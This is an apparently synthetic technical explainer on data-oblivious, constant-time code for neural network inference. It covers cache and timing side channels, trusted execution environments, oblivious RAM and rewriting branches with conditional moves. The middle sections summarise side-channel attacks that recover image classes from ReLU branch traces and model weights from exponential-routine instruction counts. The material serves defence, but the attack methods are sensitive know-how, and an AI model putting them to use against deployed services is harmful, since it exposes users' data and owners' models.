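# Data-oblivious and input-independent execution for neural network inference

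## What does it mean for a computation not to depend on its input?

Data-oblivious execution runs a program so that the instructions it executes and the memory addresses it accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. The technique comes from cryptography, where programs handle secret keys. A program can leak a secret through a side channel, which is an observable effect of the computation, such as its running time or its memory accesses. Encryption hides the contents of memory and messages, but an observer can still time the program and, from some positions, see which addresses it reads. *Let's DOIT* (Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) dates cryptographers' defences against such leaks to 1996, when Kocher first proposed timing attacks on cryptographic software.

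Neural network inference, the running of a trained model on new input, raises the same problem when the model runs on someone else's computer. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists proprietary documents and personal communications among the things people now send to language models in the cloud. The secret is a prompt and its reply instead of a key, but the leaks come from the same two features of ordinary code.

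### A branch and a table lookup

Take a short program in which `s` is a secret number from 0 to 255, while `x` and the contents of `table` are public:

```
if (s >= 128)
    r = slow(x);
else
    r = 0;
t = table[s];
```

If `slow` takes noticeably longer than setting `r` to zero, anyone who times the program learns one bit about `s`, namely whether it is at least 128. Padding the shorter side of the branch until both sides take equally long would not stop the leak, because the two sides are different instructions at different addresses. The processor's branch predictor, which programs on the same machine share, also changes state according to which side ran. In *Privacy*, Shi gives a simpler example in which a program reads one memory location if a secret bit is 1 and another if it is 0, so anyone who sees the address knows the bit.

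The lookup `table[s]` contains no branch, but the memory address it reads can still leak information about `s`. Processors move memory in cache lines, usually 64 bytes long, so a table of 256 one-byte entries fills four lines, and an observer who sees which line the program fetched learns two of the eight bits of `s`. An observer who can narrow the access down to a 32-bit word learns six. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) work through this case for the AES cipher, which uses such a table. Larger entries leak more because fewer fit in each line. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) examines the tables that models use to turn words or user attributes into vectors. In its datasets, every row was larger than a cache line, so seeing which line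 was fetched reveals the exact row.

These figures follow from a general bound. An observer who can tell apart N outcomes learns at most log₂ N bits about the secret, because the information that an observation O carries about a secret S cannot exceed the entropy of O itself:

I(S; O) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ N

An observation with N possible outcomes reveals at most log₂ N bits, so seeing which of four cache lines a program accessed reveals up to two bits, and seeing which of 64 words reveals up to six. Over k observations, the limit rises to k·log₂ N bits, which is why Intel warns that watching many encryptions may reveal a whole AES key. A small N therefore offers little protection if the attacker can make repeated observations. For example, a program might check a four-letter password one letter at a time and stop at the first mismatch. An attacker who knows the length but cannot time the check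 has 26⁴ = 456,976 candidates to search. Timing the check lets the attacker find each letter separately in at most 26 tries, or 104 for the whole password.

### The constant-time rules

Cryptographers answer with constant-time programming. As Arranz-Olmos and colleagues state them, the rules are:

1. Never branch on a condition that depends on a secret.
2. Never access memory at an address that depends on a secret.
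3. Never use an instruction on secret data if its duration varies with the data.

Rewritten to these rules, the fragment looks like this, where `cmov(c, a, b)` yields `a` if condition `c` holds and `b` otherwise:

```
r1 = slow(x);
r  = cmov(s >= 128, r1, 0);
t  = 0;
for (i = 0; i < 256; i++)
    t = cmov(i == s, table[i], t);
```

The program now runs `slow` for every `s` and discards the result when it does not need it. It selects the result with a conditional move (CMOV), a processor instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds, without branching. According to Intel, CMOV takes the same time for all arguments on all current x86 processors, and the processor loads any operand in memory before it tests the condition. The loop is a linear scan that reads every table entry in the same order and keeps only the one it needs. An observer who records every address sees the same list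 for all 256 values of `s`.

Input-independent execution requires extra work. The scan makes 256 reads when one would be enough. In Intel's example of modular exponentiation, the central operation of RSA encryption, the naive method needs an average of 1.5 multiplications per bit of the key, while the protected method always needs three.

The rules apply to the machine code that the processor executes, which the programmer usually does not write. When Intel compiled a small C function, the same compiler produced a branch without optimisation and a conditional move with optimisation. The next compiler version may produce different output. Whether code follows the third rule also depends on the processor, because on some processors even instructions that seem harmless violate it.

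"Constant-time" is also something of a misnomer, as Arranz-Olmos and colleagues admit, because the running time may vary, but only with information the observer is allowed to know. For example, encrypting a long message takes longer than encrypting a short one, which is acceptable because the length is public.

### A definition, and what it leaves public

That last condition is the core of the formal definition. Write p(x) for the public parameters of an input x, meaning the quantities that a design openly allows an observer to learn. Write T(x) for the trace: the sequence of instruction addresses and memory addresses that the program produces on x. The program is data-oblivious with respect to p if, for all inputs x and x′,

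p(x) = p(x′) implies T(x) ≈ T(x′)

For a deterministic program such as the linear scan, ≈ means that the two traces are identical. A program that draws random numbers produces a new trace on every run, so the comparison is between probability distributions of traces. Shi requires the two distributions to be exactly the same, so that even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot tell them apart. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) requires computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible computation can tell the traces apart with more than a negligible advantage. The weaker requirement is usually enough in practice, since the encryption around the system rests on the same kind of assumption.

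Data-obliviousness in this sense covers only instructions and addresses. Constant-time code must also satisfy the third rule, so a data-oblivious program can still leak information through a division instruction that runs faster on small numbers.

The strength of the guarantee then depends on p, which designers choose differently. Goldreich and Ostrovsky (1995), in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs*, compare only inputs with the same running time, which makes the running time public. A program that runs a loop `s` times passes their test but reveals `s` to anyone who can time it. Umar and colleagues leave public the model's architecture, the frequency of requests and the number of features that each request looks up. TENNOR, a system for training very wide networks, hides the values of the input features but not which of them are non-zero. This exposes much of the information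 in sparse data, since a record of a person's purchases is little more than a list of which features are non-zero. Qu and colleagues describe a remedy, a front end that computes on every feature including the zeros, and estimate that it would add at most 0.07% to the running time of a batch.

Prompt length is the most common public parameter for language models. Lee and colleagues treat the length in bytes as observable under any practical scheme and propose rounding requests up to a few standard sizes. By the log₂ N bound, if a service pads every prompt to one of eight sizes, the size reveals at most three bits about the prompt.

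### Four observers

How much of the trace an observer gets depends on where the observer sits.

A remote user or a network eavesdropper sees when packets arrive and how large they are. They can learn about memory addresses only through the addresses' effect on the total time. Such observers matter because the attack is easy to carry out. *Eliminating Timing Side-channels. A Tutorial* points out that an attacker can exploit timing from a distance and without special equipment, unlike power consumption or electromagnetic radiation.

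Another tenant on the same machine runs an ordinary program that shares caches, branch predictors and execution units with the victim's. The tenant cannot read the victim's addresses directly but can infer them, for instance by filling part of the cache, waiting, and then timing its own memory accesses to see which entries the victim has pushed out. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used cache side channels of this kind to attack language models running on a local machine. They found that the values and positions of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes) leaked, exposing both the user's input and the model's output.

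The machine's operator controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and so decides which pages of memory a program may use. By withdrawing a page, typically 4,096 bytes, the operator causes a fault when the program touches it. Cache attacks then narrow the access to a single cache line. Qu et al. and Lee et al. both assume an adversary who can see which pages and cache lines a program accesses. This is the natural assumption for work on cloud inference, because the customer cannot supervise the operator.

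Someone with physical access can probe the wires between processor and memory, or measure power and radiation. Data-oblivious code helps keep the addresses on those wires from revealing the input. It protects much less against power measurements, because power consumption varies with the data values themselves. Umar et al. and Qu et al. both exclude power analysis from their threat models.

### Trusted execution environments

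Code alone cannot protect a customer's data from the machine's operator, who can normally read the customer's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the operator cannot read, because the processor encrypts it and blocks access from outside. The processor also offers attestation, a signed statement that lets a remote user check what code is running before sending it data. A TEE can be an enclave, which holds one program, as in Intel SGX, or a confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole system with its own operating system, as in Intel TDX. In a lecture at Graz University of Technology, Neela (2025) dates TDX and Arm's equivalent to 2021 and AMD's SEV-SNP to 2020. Nvidia has since extended the protection to its graphics processors, beginning with the H100, so a language model can run entirely inside TEEs.

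The makers of this hardware exclude most side channels from their security guarantees. Neela lists them as out of scope for SGX. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) traced the memory accesses of TDX virtual machines from the host, down to single cache lines. Intel responded in its own *TDXRay* security announcement (2026) that the attack relies on memory accesses that depend on secrets, and that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's published guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin classifies the techniques as known, documented and out of scope.

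This position has an engineering reason. The host still has to allocate memory to its guests, and guests still share caches because sharing makes cloud machines cheap. Lee and colleagues report that part of the tracing in the TDX attack used page-management functions that TDX itself gives the host. Hardware could hide the addresses, but Umar and colleagues note that no current TEE does so. Software that follows the constant-time rules has no secret-dependent addresses to observe. Hornetz and colleagues object that this shifts the burden to application developers, who lack practical tools even to measure what their programs leak. The objection seems fair, because cryptographic libraries are small and maintained by specialists, whereas the software that serves a language model is large, changes constantly, and is written mostly by people optimising for speed.

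### Oblivious RAM

A linear scan hides a lookup perfectly, but the work it takes grows in proportion to the size of the table. Goldreich and Ostrovsky introduced oblivious RAM (ORAM), which stores and reshuffles data so that the observed accesses do not reveal which item the program requested. In the usual description, a trusted client keeps a little private state and an untrusted server holds N encrypted blocks. With a TEE, the protected program is the client and main memory is the server.

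Shi explains the central idea, that a block must move after each use, with a scheme in which blocks stay put. The client shuffles all the blocks into a secret order and leaves them there. The first read of a block is at a random-looking location and reveals nothing to the server. A second read of that block goes to the same location, which reveals that both requests were for the same thing. Over time, these repetitions reveal how often each item is requested, and those frequencies identify the items.

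Square-root ORAM postpones moving blocks to new positions until √N requests have passed. The client adds √N dummy blocks to the N real ones, shuffles everything, and keeps the blocks it has already fetched in a private area called a stash. For each request it scans the whole stash. If the wanted block is not there, the client reads it from its shuffled position. Otherwise it reads the next unused dummy, so the server sees one fresh read either way. After √N requests the dummies may have run out, so the client reshuffles the entire store with an oblivious sorting procedure. The reshuffle takes O(N log² N) operations, an average of O(√N log² N) per request.

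Tree ORAM moves each block as soon as it is accessed. *Path ORAM* (Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) introduced the best-known version, in which the server's memory forms a binary tree. Each node is a bucket with room for Z blocks, and Z = 4 is enough. The client assigns every block to a random leaf and keeps it somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf, or in the stash if the path has no room. To fetch a block, the client looks up its leaf in a position map, reads the whole path, assigns the block a new random leaf, then re-encrypts everything and writes the path back. The server sees a sequence of random paths. Each access moves 2Z·log₂ N blocks.

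Lookups in the position map also depend on secrets, so the client can store the map in a smaller ORAM, that ORAM's map in a still smaller one, and so on. With this recursion, each access transfers O(log N) blocks if the blocks are at least on the order of log² N bits, and O(log² N) blocks if they are small.

| Method | Cost per access | For N = 65,536, constants set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scan | N | 65,536 |
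| Square-root ORAM | O(√N log² N), reshuffling included | 65,536 |
| Path ORAM with Z = 4 | 2Z log₂ N, position map not included | 128 |

The tie in the table is exact because √N equals log₂² N when N is 2¹⁶. By this rough count, the original square-root scheme beats a plain scan only once N reaches about the size of a language model's vocabulary, unless the reshuffling can be done without delaying requests.

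Goldreich and Ostrovsky also proved that every ORAM has at least a logarithmic slowdown, under certain restrictions that Larsen and Nielsen largely removed in 2018. *OptORAMa*, by Asharov, Komargodski and colleagues, matches that bound with O(log N) overhead, but acknowledges that its scheme has "huge constants". For small arrays, constants can matter more than asymptotic overhead. Zahur, Wang and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Square-Root ORAM* (2016) that even the best earlier schemes beat a linear scan only for arrays of more than about 100 elements. They lowered that threshold to 8 blocks by redesigning the square-root scheme, which is asymptotically worse. Their setting was two-party secure computation, where every operation is far slower than on an ordinary processor, so these thresholds do not apply to a TEE and need to be measured again for neural networks.

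ORAM has two further limits. First, the classical model assumes that nobody can watch the client, but the operator of a TEE sees which cache lines the client's code touches as it searches the stash and the position map. That code must therefore be oblivious too, a requirement that Qu and colleagues call double obliviousness, after the earlier system Oblix. Second, ORAM hides which items a program fetches, but not how many or when. Stefanov and colleagues explicitly leave request timing out of scope. If the number of lookups depends on the text of a prompt, even a perfect ORAM reveals that number.

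### The path of a request

A language model's tokenizer splits the text of a request into tokens and looks up each token's numeric ID in tables. Lee and colleagues place this step on the server, where the operator can watch it. Umar and colleagues assume it happens on the user's device, which removes it from the problem.

The model then uses each token ID as an index into an embedding table, just as the example program used `s`. The table typically has a few tens of thousands of rows, and each row is a vector of between 768 and 8,192 numbers. After adding information about each token's position, the model passes the vectors through many layers. These alternate between attention, which combines information from different tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. A final layer turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the serving software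 uses those scores to pick the next token, either by taking the highest-scoring one or by a weighted random draw.

The software appends that token to the text and feeds the result back in to get the next one. The prefill phase processes the whole prompt at once, and the decode phase produces the reply token by token. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply, and it includes the tokenizer's work as well as prefill. Decoding continues until the model produces a special end token, so the number of rounds depends on the reply.

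## Which parts of a neural network behave differently for different inputs?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is the same for every input. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually adds biases, both of which are numbers learned in training. The order of the multiplications depends only on the sizes of the matrices. Data-dependent branches appear mostly in the small functions between the multiplications, and nearly always result from how the code is written.

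Mathematically, no operation with fixed-size inputs and outputs has to behave differently for different inputs. A hardware designer could build the operation as a circuit of logic gates, and the same gates would process any values. Software can imitate the circuit with some loss of speed. The slowdown is serious only where a shortcut saves most of the work, as when a model looks up one row of an embedding table, sends a token to a few specialised subnetworks, or stops at the end of a reply.

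### An audit of the operations

| Operation | What it computes | How ordinary code can come to depend on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | Σₖ aᵢₖbₖⱼ for every i and j | Skipping zeros |
| Convolution | Similar sums over a small window that slides across an image | Skipping zeros |
| Normalisation | (x − mean) / spread, then a fixed scale and shift | No branch, but division and square root can vary in duration |
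| ReLU | max(0, x) | A branch on the sign of x |
| Max-pooling | The largest value in each small window | A branch at each comparison |
| Argmax | The position of the largest score | A branch at each comparison |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | Special cases in the exponential routine or the framework |
| Tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | Special cases in the exponential routine |
| GELU | x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution | Special cases in the routine that approximates Φ |
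| Softmax | exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) | Special cases in the exponential routine |
| Attention | Weighted averages, with weights from a softmax | Softmax's cases, and corrections when scores are large |

Matrix multiplication, convolution and normalisation contain no comparisons. In *PRIVADO*, Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018) audited the layers of Torch, a deep learning framework, and attributed over 90% of the computation in many networks to convolution. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses a mean and spread stored during training. Language models usually compute the mean and spread from the current vector instead, and the number of steps depends only on the vector's length.

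These operations become data-dependent when someone speeds them up by skipping zeros. Skipping them saves work without changing the result, since multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, and ReLU produces many zeros. Hardware can also run faster on zeros without the programmer seeing it. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) timed the matrix unit in recent Intel server processors. A program with 1,000 multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when the matrices contained no zeros and 38,747 when they contained only zeros.

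ReLU, max-pooling and argmax all pick the larger of two values. Grover and colleagues call the usual code for this an assign-or-nothing pattern, because each branch either assigns a value to a variable or does nothing. They found this pattern in 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions (the nonlinear functions that follow the multiplications). A conditional move can replace such a branch, because the branch only determines which value to keep.

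Argmax reveals the most of the three. A scan that branches at each new maximum takes that branch for the last time at the position of the largest value, so the trace reveals the model's answer, such as the class of an image or the next token of a reply. Umar and colleagues found that an argmax built from conditional moves instead of branches took less than 0.4% of a language model's generation time.

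Whether ReLU branches can depend on the compiler's settings, as with Intel's small C function. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, found the same for a ReLU compiled for an Intel enclave, which contained a jump only with optimisation off. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, compiled a one-line ReLU for an ARM chip and found no jump at any optimisation level.

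### What a branching ReLU reveals

Grover and colleagues showed in 2018 how much those branches can reveal. They considered two image classifiers that run in SGX enclaves and receive encrypted images. One, a simple layered network, recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 99% accuracy. The other, a small convolutional network called LeNet, sorted colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, such as aeroplane and horse, with 79% accuracy.

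Torch's ReLU overwrote a value if it was zero or less and otherwise left it unchanged. The two sides of the branch touched different memory pages, so an operating system that gave the enclave very little physical memory could tell from the page faults which side had run. The trace revealed whether each neuron was active, but not how strongly.

The attacker is also a customer of the service. It submits its own images, receives their classes, and records the bits that go with each image. Grover and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to up to 10,000 such examples. This classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the bits, then converts the scores into probabilities. It correctly guessed the class of 97% of held-out MNIST images and 71% of held-out CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 10% for random guessing. These accuracies are for an attacker that sees the whole address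 trace, which Grover and colleagues describe as a worst case.

The classifier needed bits only from the last one or two ReLU layers. The reason lies in how a network reaches its decision. If h is the vector of activations that leaves the last ReLU layer, the final layer gives class c the score

score(c) = w(c)·h + b(c)

and the network picks the class with the highest score. This step can only weigh and add, so training adjusts the earlier layers until a weighted sum of h separates the classes. Many neurons in the last ReLU layer end up active for some classes and at zero for others. The on-off pattern loses the strength of each activation but keeps much of that arrangement. In effect, the attacker's logistic regression relearns the network's final step with bits in place of activations, which explains why its accuracy comes so close to the model's own. Naming one of ten classes takes only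 log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a layer of 50 neurons exposes up to 50.

The attack recovered the image's class but not the image itself. In a radiology service, one of the uses Grover and colleagues consider, the class may be the diagnosis. Their remedy was to automatically replace the branches with conditional moves.

### Smooth functions and the code behind them

ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is unsurprising for its code to branch there. The formulas for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax contain no separate cases. Grover and colleagues judged sigmoid and tanh free of input-dependent accesses "as seen from the formulas", and Umar and colleagues wrote that softmax and GELU "involve deterministic mathematical operations and are oblivious". But determinism doesn't make an operation oblivious, because it only means that the same input always gives the same result, and obliviousness is about how execution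 compares between different inputs. For example, the lookup `table[s]` is deterministic, but its address depends on `s`.

The trouble usually starts with the exponential. A common routine writes x as k·ln 2 + r, where k is a whole number and r is small, and then uses

eˣ = 2ᵏ·eʳ

with a short formula to approximate eʳ. Programmers add shortcuts for easy inputs. If x lies within about 0.35 of zero, k is zero and the routine can skip the first step. Up to about 1.04, k is 1 or −1 and needs no calculation. Above 88.72 the result is too large for a 32-bit number, and below about −104 it rounds to zero, so in both cases the routine returns early.

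The 32-bit exponential function in tlibc, the C library that Intel supplies for SGX enclaves, has 11 cases of this kind. Spielman and colleagues counted 17 instructions when the result was too large and 18 when it was too small, far fewer than for an ordinary input. They observed the difference with SGX-Step, which interrupts an enclave after every instruction and so reveals exactly how many instructions the enclave executes on each memory page.

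From these counts they recovered a model's weights. A neuron with weights w and bias b passes the sum w·x + b to its activation function. If the attacker controls the input x and finds the point where the trace changes from the ordinary case to the "too large" case, then

w·x + b = 88.72168

Each such point gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias, and enough equations determine them all. The attacker does not need to see the model's output.

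Spielman and colleagues mainly attacked a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs, built with TensorFlow Lite Micro, a compact framework for microcontrollers. Its first hidden layer had 100 neurons, and they chose the plain exponential as its activation function to make the demonstration clear. They recovered all 1,200 parameters of that layer. The average error fell below 1% after 20 search steps per parameter and to about 0.04% after 55, which by their formula require 24,000 and 66,000 runs of the model, plus some calibration. A few parameters had much larger errors, and the worst was still off by about 15% after 55 steps. They suspect numerical problems, particularly for neurons with very small weights.

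A second network, trained to multiply two numbers, used the more realistic sigmoid. The leak came from the framework's code, which directly returns 1 for inputs above about 16.6 and switches to a different formula below −9. The final error in the first layer averaged about 0.003%, with a maximum of 0.035%.

Deeper layers were harder to attack because the attacker cannot feed them arbitrary values. A sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, which may be too small to push the next layer across a threshold. For one second-layer neuron with five unknowns, Spielman and colleagues found 35 usable points but could not solve for the parameters because they lacked the signs. Normalising the model's inputs would also hamper the fast search used on the first layer.

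They then examined how common frameworks compute the same functions on ordinary processors. "Leaks" in the table means that they found data-dependent memory accesses or branches.

| Framework and build | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro with tlibc, not optimised | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro with tlibc, optimised for size | Safe | Leaks | Leaks |
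| TensorFlow Lite Micro with the Linux C library, optimised for size | Safe | Leaks | Leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| TensorFlow | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| PyTorch | Safe | Leaks | Safe only with AVX |

The safe entries are safe more because their code was optimized for speed than because it was designed for security. Fast mathematics libraries use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and make branching inefficient. PyTorch's softmax uses them if the processor reports support for AVX, Intel's vector instructions. Inside an SGX enclave, that report typically comes through the untrusted operating system, which could falsely indicate that AVX is unavailable and so force PyTorch to use the leaky version.

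The claim that smooth functions are inherently oblivious is therefore true of the formulas but not of some widely used code. Grover and colleagues looked for branches in the source of the deep learning framework, one level above the C library that contained the problem. They also compared full execution traces for different inputs and found no differences after their fix. These tests used image classifiers, where ReLU is the standard choice, so they probably never ran sigmoid or tanh.

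Umar and colleagues ran their models in PyTorch. Their recommendation model ends with a sigmoid, which leaks in PyTorch according to the later survey. Unless their build used a different routine, an attacker could use the trace to narrow down the predicted probability that a user clicks on an item. Their softmax was probably safe because their processor supported AVX.

The evidence on GELU is less certain. Spielman and colleagues list it among the functions that rely on exponentials but did not test it. The best evidence comes from Tyvodar and colleagues, who timed ordinary implementations on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller for inputs from −500 to 500. GELU took between 96 and 503 cycles, sigmoid between 121 and 212, and tanh between 122 and 225. Their replacements compute a fixed ratio of two polynomials and select the result with bit masks. The replacements took 108 cycles for every input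 tested, with an error of at most 0.0005 for the three functions. This shows that smooth functions can run in the same time for every input, at least on a simple chip and with a small loss of precision.

### Attention

Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into proportions with a softmax, and uses the proportions to average another set of vectors. Its matrix multiplications follow a fixed pattern. Each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the software skips the other pairs. Which pairs it skips depends only on the tokens' positions, so the skipping reveals only the input's length.

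The softmax inside attention has a complication of its own. For scores Sᵢⱼ, the proportions are

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ − mᵢ)

and any constant mᵢ gives the same answer, because the factor exp(−mᵢ) cancels. Programmers normally set mᵢ to the largest score in the row so that no exponential becomes too large. The search for a maximum is a numerical precaution, and the result does not depend on it.

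Fast attention code for graphics processors reads the scores in blocks and keeps a running maximum. When the maximum rises, the code normally rescales what it has accumulated. FlashAttention-4, a recent version of the most widely used code, skips the rescaling unless the maximum has risen by more than a set threshold, as *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) describes. This saves time, but whether the code rescales now depends on the scores, and therefore on the text.

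Setting the constant in advance removes the condition. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) does this for attention in which every token sees every other. Together with other changes, this made the forward pass 13% faster than FlashAttention-4. A fixed constant works only if the scores stay within a suitable range. For the attention used in language models, Stashuk and colleagues instead take the maximum of the first block and recompute a tile of 256 rows if later scores fail a numerical check, so the amount of work depends on the data. They wrote this code for training, but the same design in a cloud service would make some prompts slower than others of equal length. Whether an observer could detect so small a difference is an open question.

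### The user's input and the model's weights

The ReLU attack and the exponential attack exploit the same dependence but expose different people's secrets. A branch in an activation function leaks information about w·x + b, which combines the owner's weights w with the user's input x. An attacker who chooses x can learn about w, and one who has studied how the model responds can learn about another person's x. Grover and colleagues' attack targets a customer who submits an image, while Spielman and colleagues' attack targets the company that owns the model.

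An attacker who can query the model many times can recover weights more easily than inputs because the weights stay the same between queries. Each run may reveal only which of 11 cases a neuron fell into, but the attacker can combine results from tens of thousands of chosen inputs to recover precise weights. A private image may pass through the model only once, leaving the attacker a single trace. The ReLU attack shows that one trace can be enough when the secret is as small as a class label.

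Code can protect a user's input but expose the model's weights, or the reverse. If a model's owner has set many weights to zero to save computation and the software skips them, the skipped positions are the same for every input. The trace then reveals which weights are zero but nothing about the input. Dizani and colleagues used 50 minutes of timing measurements alone to identify which of 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero. If the software instead skips zero activations, the trace depends on the user's input.

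Timing can also reveal the architecture, though most designs treat it as public. On Tyvodar and colleagues' microcontroller, an ordinary ReLU took 9 cycles and an ordinary sigmoid averaged 161, so the two are easy to tell apart.

If the weights are public too, as with openly published models, only the input needs protection. If the weights are secret, data-oblivious code prevents only one way of stealing them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that uses only queries, with no side channel, to recover weights and biases from networks with GELU, sigmoid and other smooth activation functions.

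## How are the ordinary layers made data-oblivious, and at what cost?

Programmers first removed data-dependent branches from machine-learning code by hand. Grover and colleagues then automated this for image classifiers and measured an average slowdown of about 1%.

### Rewriting algorithms by hand

*Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) considers organisations that want to train a model on their combined data without revealing it to one another or to the cloud provider. Each organisation sends encrypted data to an SGX enclave, which runs an algorithm they have all agreed on.

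The enclave's code uses a small library of oblivious primitives. The simplest ones compare two values and conditionally move one of them inside the processor's registers, which someone watching memory can't see. The code reads an array element with a linear scan and sorts with a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps.

Ohrimenko and colleagues rewrote five kinds of algorithm with these primitives: neural networks, support vector machines, decision trees, matrix factorisation and k-means clustering. A decision tree is harder to protect than an ordinary neural network layer because each comparison determines which node the program reads next, so the code has to hide a memory address as well as a branch. For the neural network, Grover and colleagues put the overhead of obliviousness at about 0.3% on the MNIST digits. They note that Ohrimenko and colleagues' approach required manual changes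 to each algorithm and did not cover pooling layers.

### Automating the conversion

Grover and colleagues' system, Privado, relies on the assign-or-nothing pattern to convert the Torch framework automatically. Unlike the `slow(x)` branch in the opening example, a branch with this pattern has no long computation to run and discard, so a single conditional move is enough.

The conversion has four steps:

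1. The tool parses the library's source code and lists its conditional statements, including loop conditions.
2. It traces how data flows between functions to find the conditions that depend on inputs, and sets aside those that depend only on public values, such as the size of the network.
3. It runs a taint analysis, which marks the user's input and the model's weights and biases as sensitive, then marks every variable computed from them. A branch that tests a marked variable may leak.
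4. It rewrites each such branch with a conditional move.

Because the analysis marks weights as well as inputs, the conversion protects both the model's owner and its users. Grover and colleagues inspected a sample of the flagged branches and found that all of them fitted the pattern. They also checked by hand that the rewritten code computed the same results. They then ran the models under a tool that logs every instruction and memory address, and compared the logs for different images.

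### ReLU and max-pooling, before and after

With the threshold set to zero, Torch's ReLU amounts to this:

```
if (x <= 0)
    x = 0;
```

Suppose that `x` is −0.7 in one run and 1.3 in another. Both runs load `x` and compare it with zero. The first run then writes a zero to memory, while the second jumps past the assignment. The oblivious version always writes:

```
a = x;
a = cmov(a <= 0, 0, a);
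x = a;
```

Both runs now load `x`, compare it, make a conditional move in registers and write to the same address. The first run writes 0, and the second overwrites 1.3 with the same value. The only extra work is the conditional move and the second run's redundant write. For floating-point numbers, Privado uses FCMOV, a variant of the conditional move instruction.

Max-pooling repeats a similar step for each value in a window. Take a 2 by 2 window that contains 3, 1, 4 and 2, and start the running maximum at minus infinity:

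| Value read | Maximum so far | Original code | Oblivious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −∞ | Assigns 3 | Writes 3 |
| 1 | 3 | Does nothing | Writes 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Assigns 4 | Writes 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Does nothing | Writes 4 |

The last assignment in the original code reveals that the third value is the largest. The whole pattern reveals more. If the four values are distinct and every order is equally likely, the k-th value is a new maximum with probability 1/k, independently of the earlier steps. The first assignment always happens, so the information in the pattern is

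h(1/2) + h(1/3) + h(1/4) ≈ 1 + 0.92 + 0.81 = 2.73 bits

where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. The full order of four values contains log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 bits, so the branches in one small window give away more than half of it. The oblivious version performs the same reads and writes for every order and reveals none of it.

### The cost of obliviousness and the cost of the enclave

Grover and colleagues timed 11 image classifiers outside an enclave, inside an enclave, and inside an enclave with conditional moves to make them oblivious. The table shows results for six of these models. The obliviousness column compares the two enclave versions, and the total compares the oblivious version with the ordinary one outside the enclave.

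| Model | Outside (s) | Inside (s) | Inside, oblivious (s) | Obliviousness | Total | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.000726 | 3.7% | −27.4% | 0.6 |
| VGG19 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.611 | 0.2% | −1.4% | 90 |
| ResNet-110 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.324 | 1.3% | −14.6% | 81 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.51 | 6.19 | 6.207 | 0.3% | 37.6% | 332 |
| DenseNet | 3.08 | 5.60 | 5.639 | 0.7% | 83.1% | 547 |
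| AlexNet | 0.99 | 1.88 | 1.885 | 0.3% | 90.4% | 258 |

Obliviousness added about 1% overhead on average across the 11 models. LeNet's figure is higher but rough, because its time inside the enclave is given to only one significant digit. The total overhead averaged 17.18% and ranged from −27.4% to 90.4%.

Most of that total came from the enclave's limited memory. It had about 90 MB of usable protected memory, so larger models had to keep swapping encrypted pages in and out. The six models that exceeded the limit averaged 46% slower inside the enclave than outside. The five that fitted ran faster inside, which Grover and colleagues attribute to more efficient memory allocation in Intel's enclave library. Batching several images could push a model over the limit. SqueezeNet, another small model, was faster than its unprotected version for one image but slower for three.

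Other early measurements were worse. *Occlumency* (2019) reports that inference took 6.4 times as long inside an SGX enclave as outside, and attributes the slowdown to the small protected memory and the extra work of encrypting each access.

Newer hardware has largely removed the paging problem. Umar and colleagues, for example, had 64 GB of enclave memory. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 language models on a single Intel processor and found that SGX reduced throughput by about 5–6% and TDX by about 6–11%. Spreading a model over two processors raised the TDX overhead to 12–24%, partly because the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. These figures don't include oblivious rewriting, so they update Privado's 17% figure but not its 1% figure.

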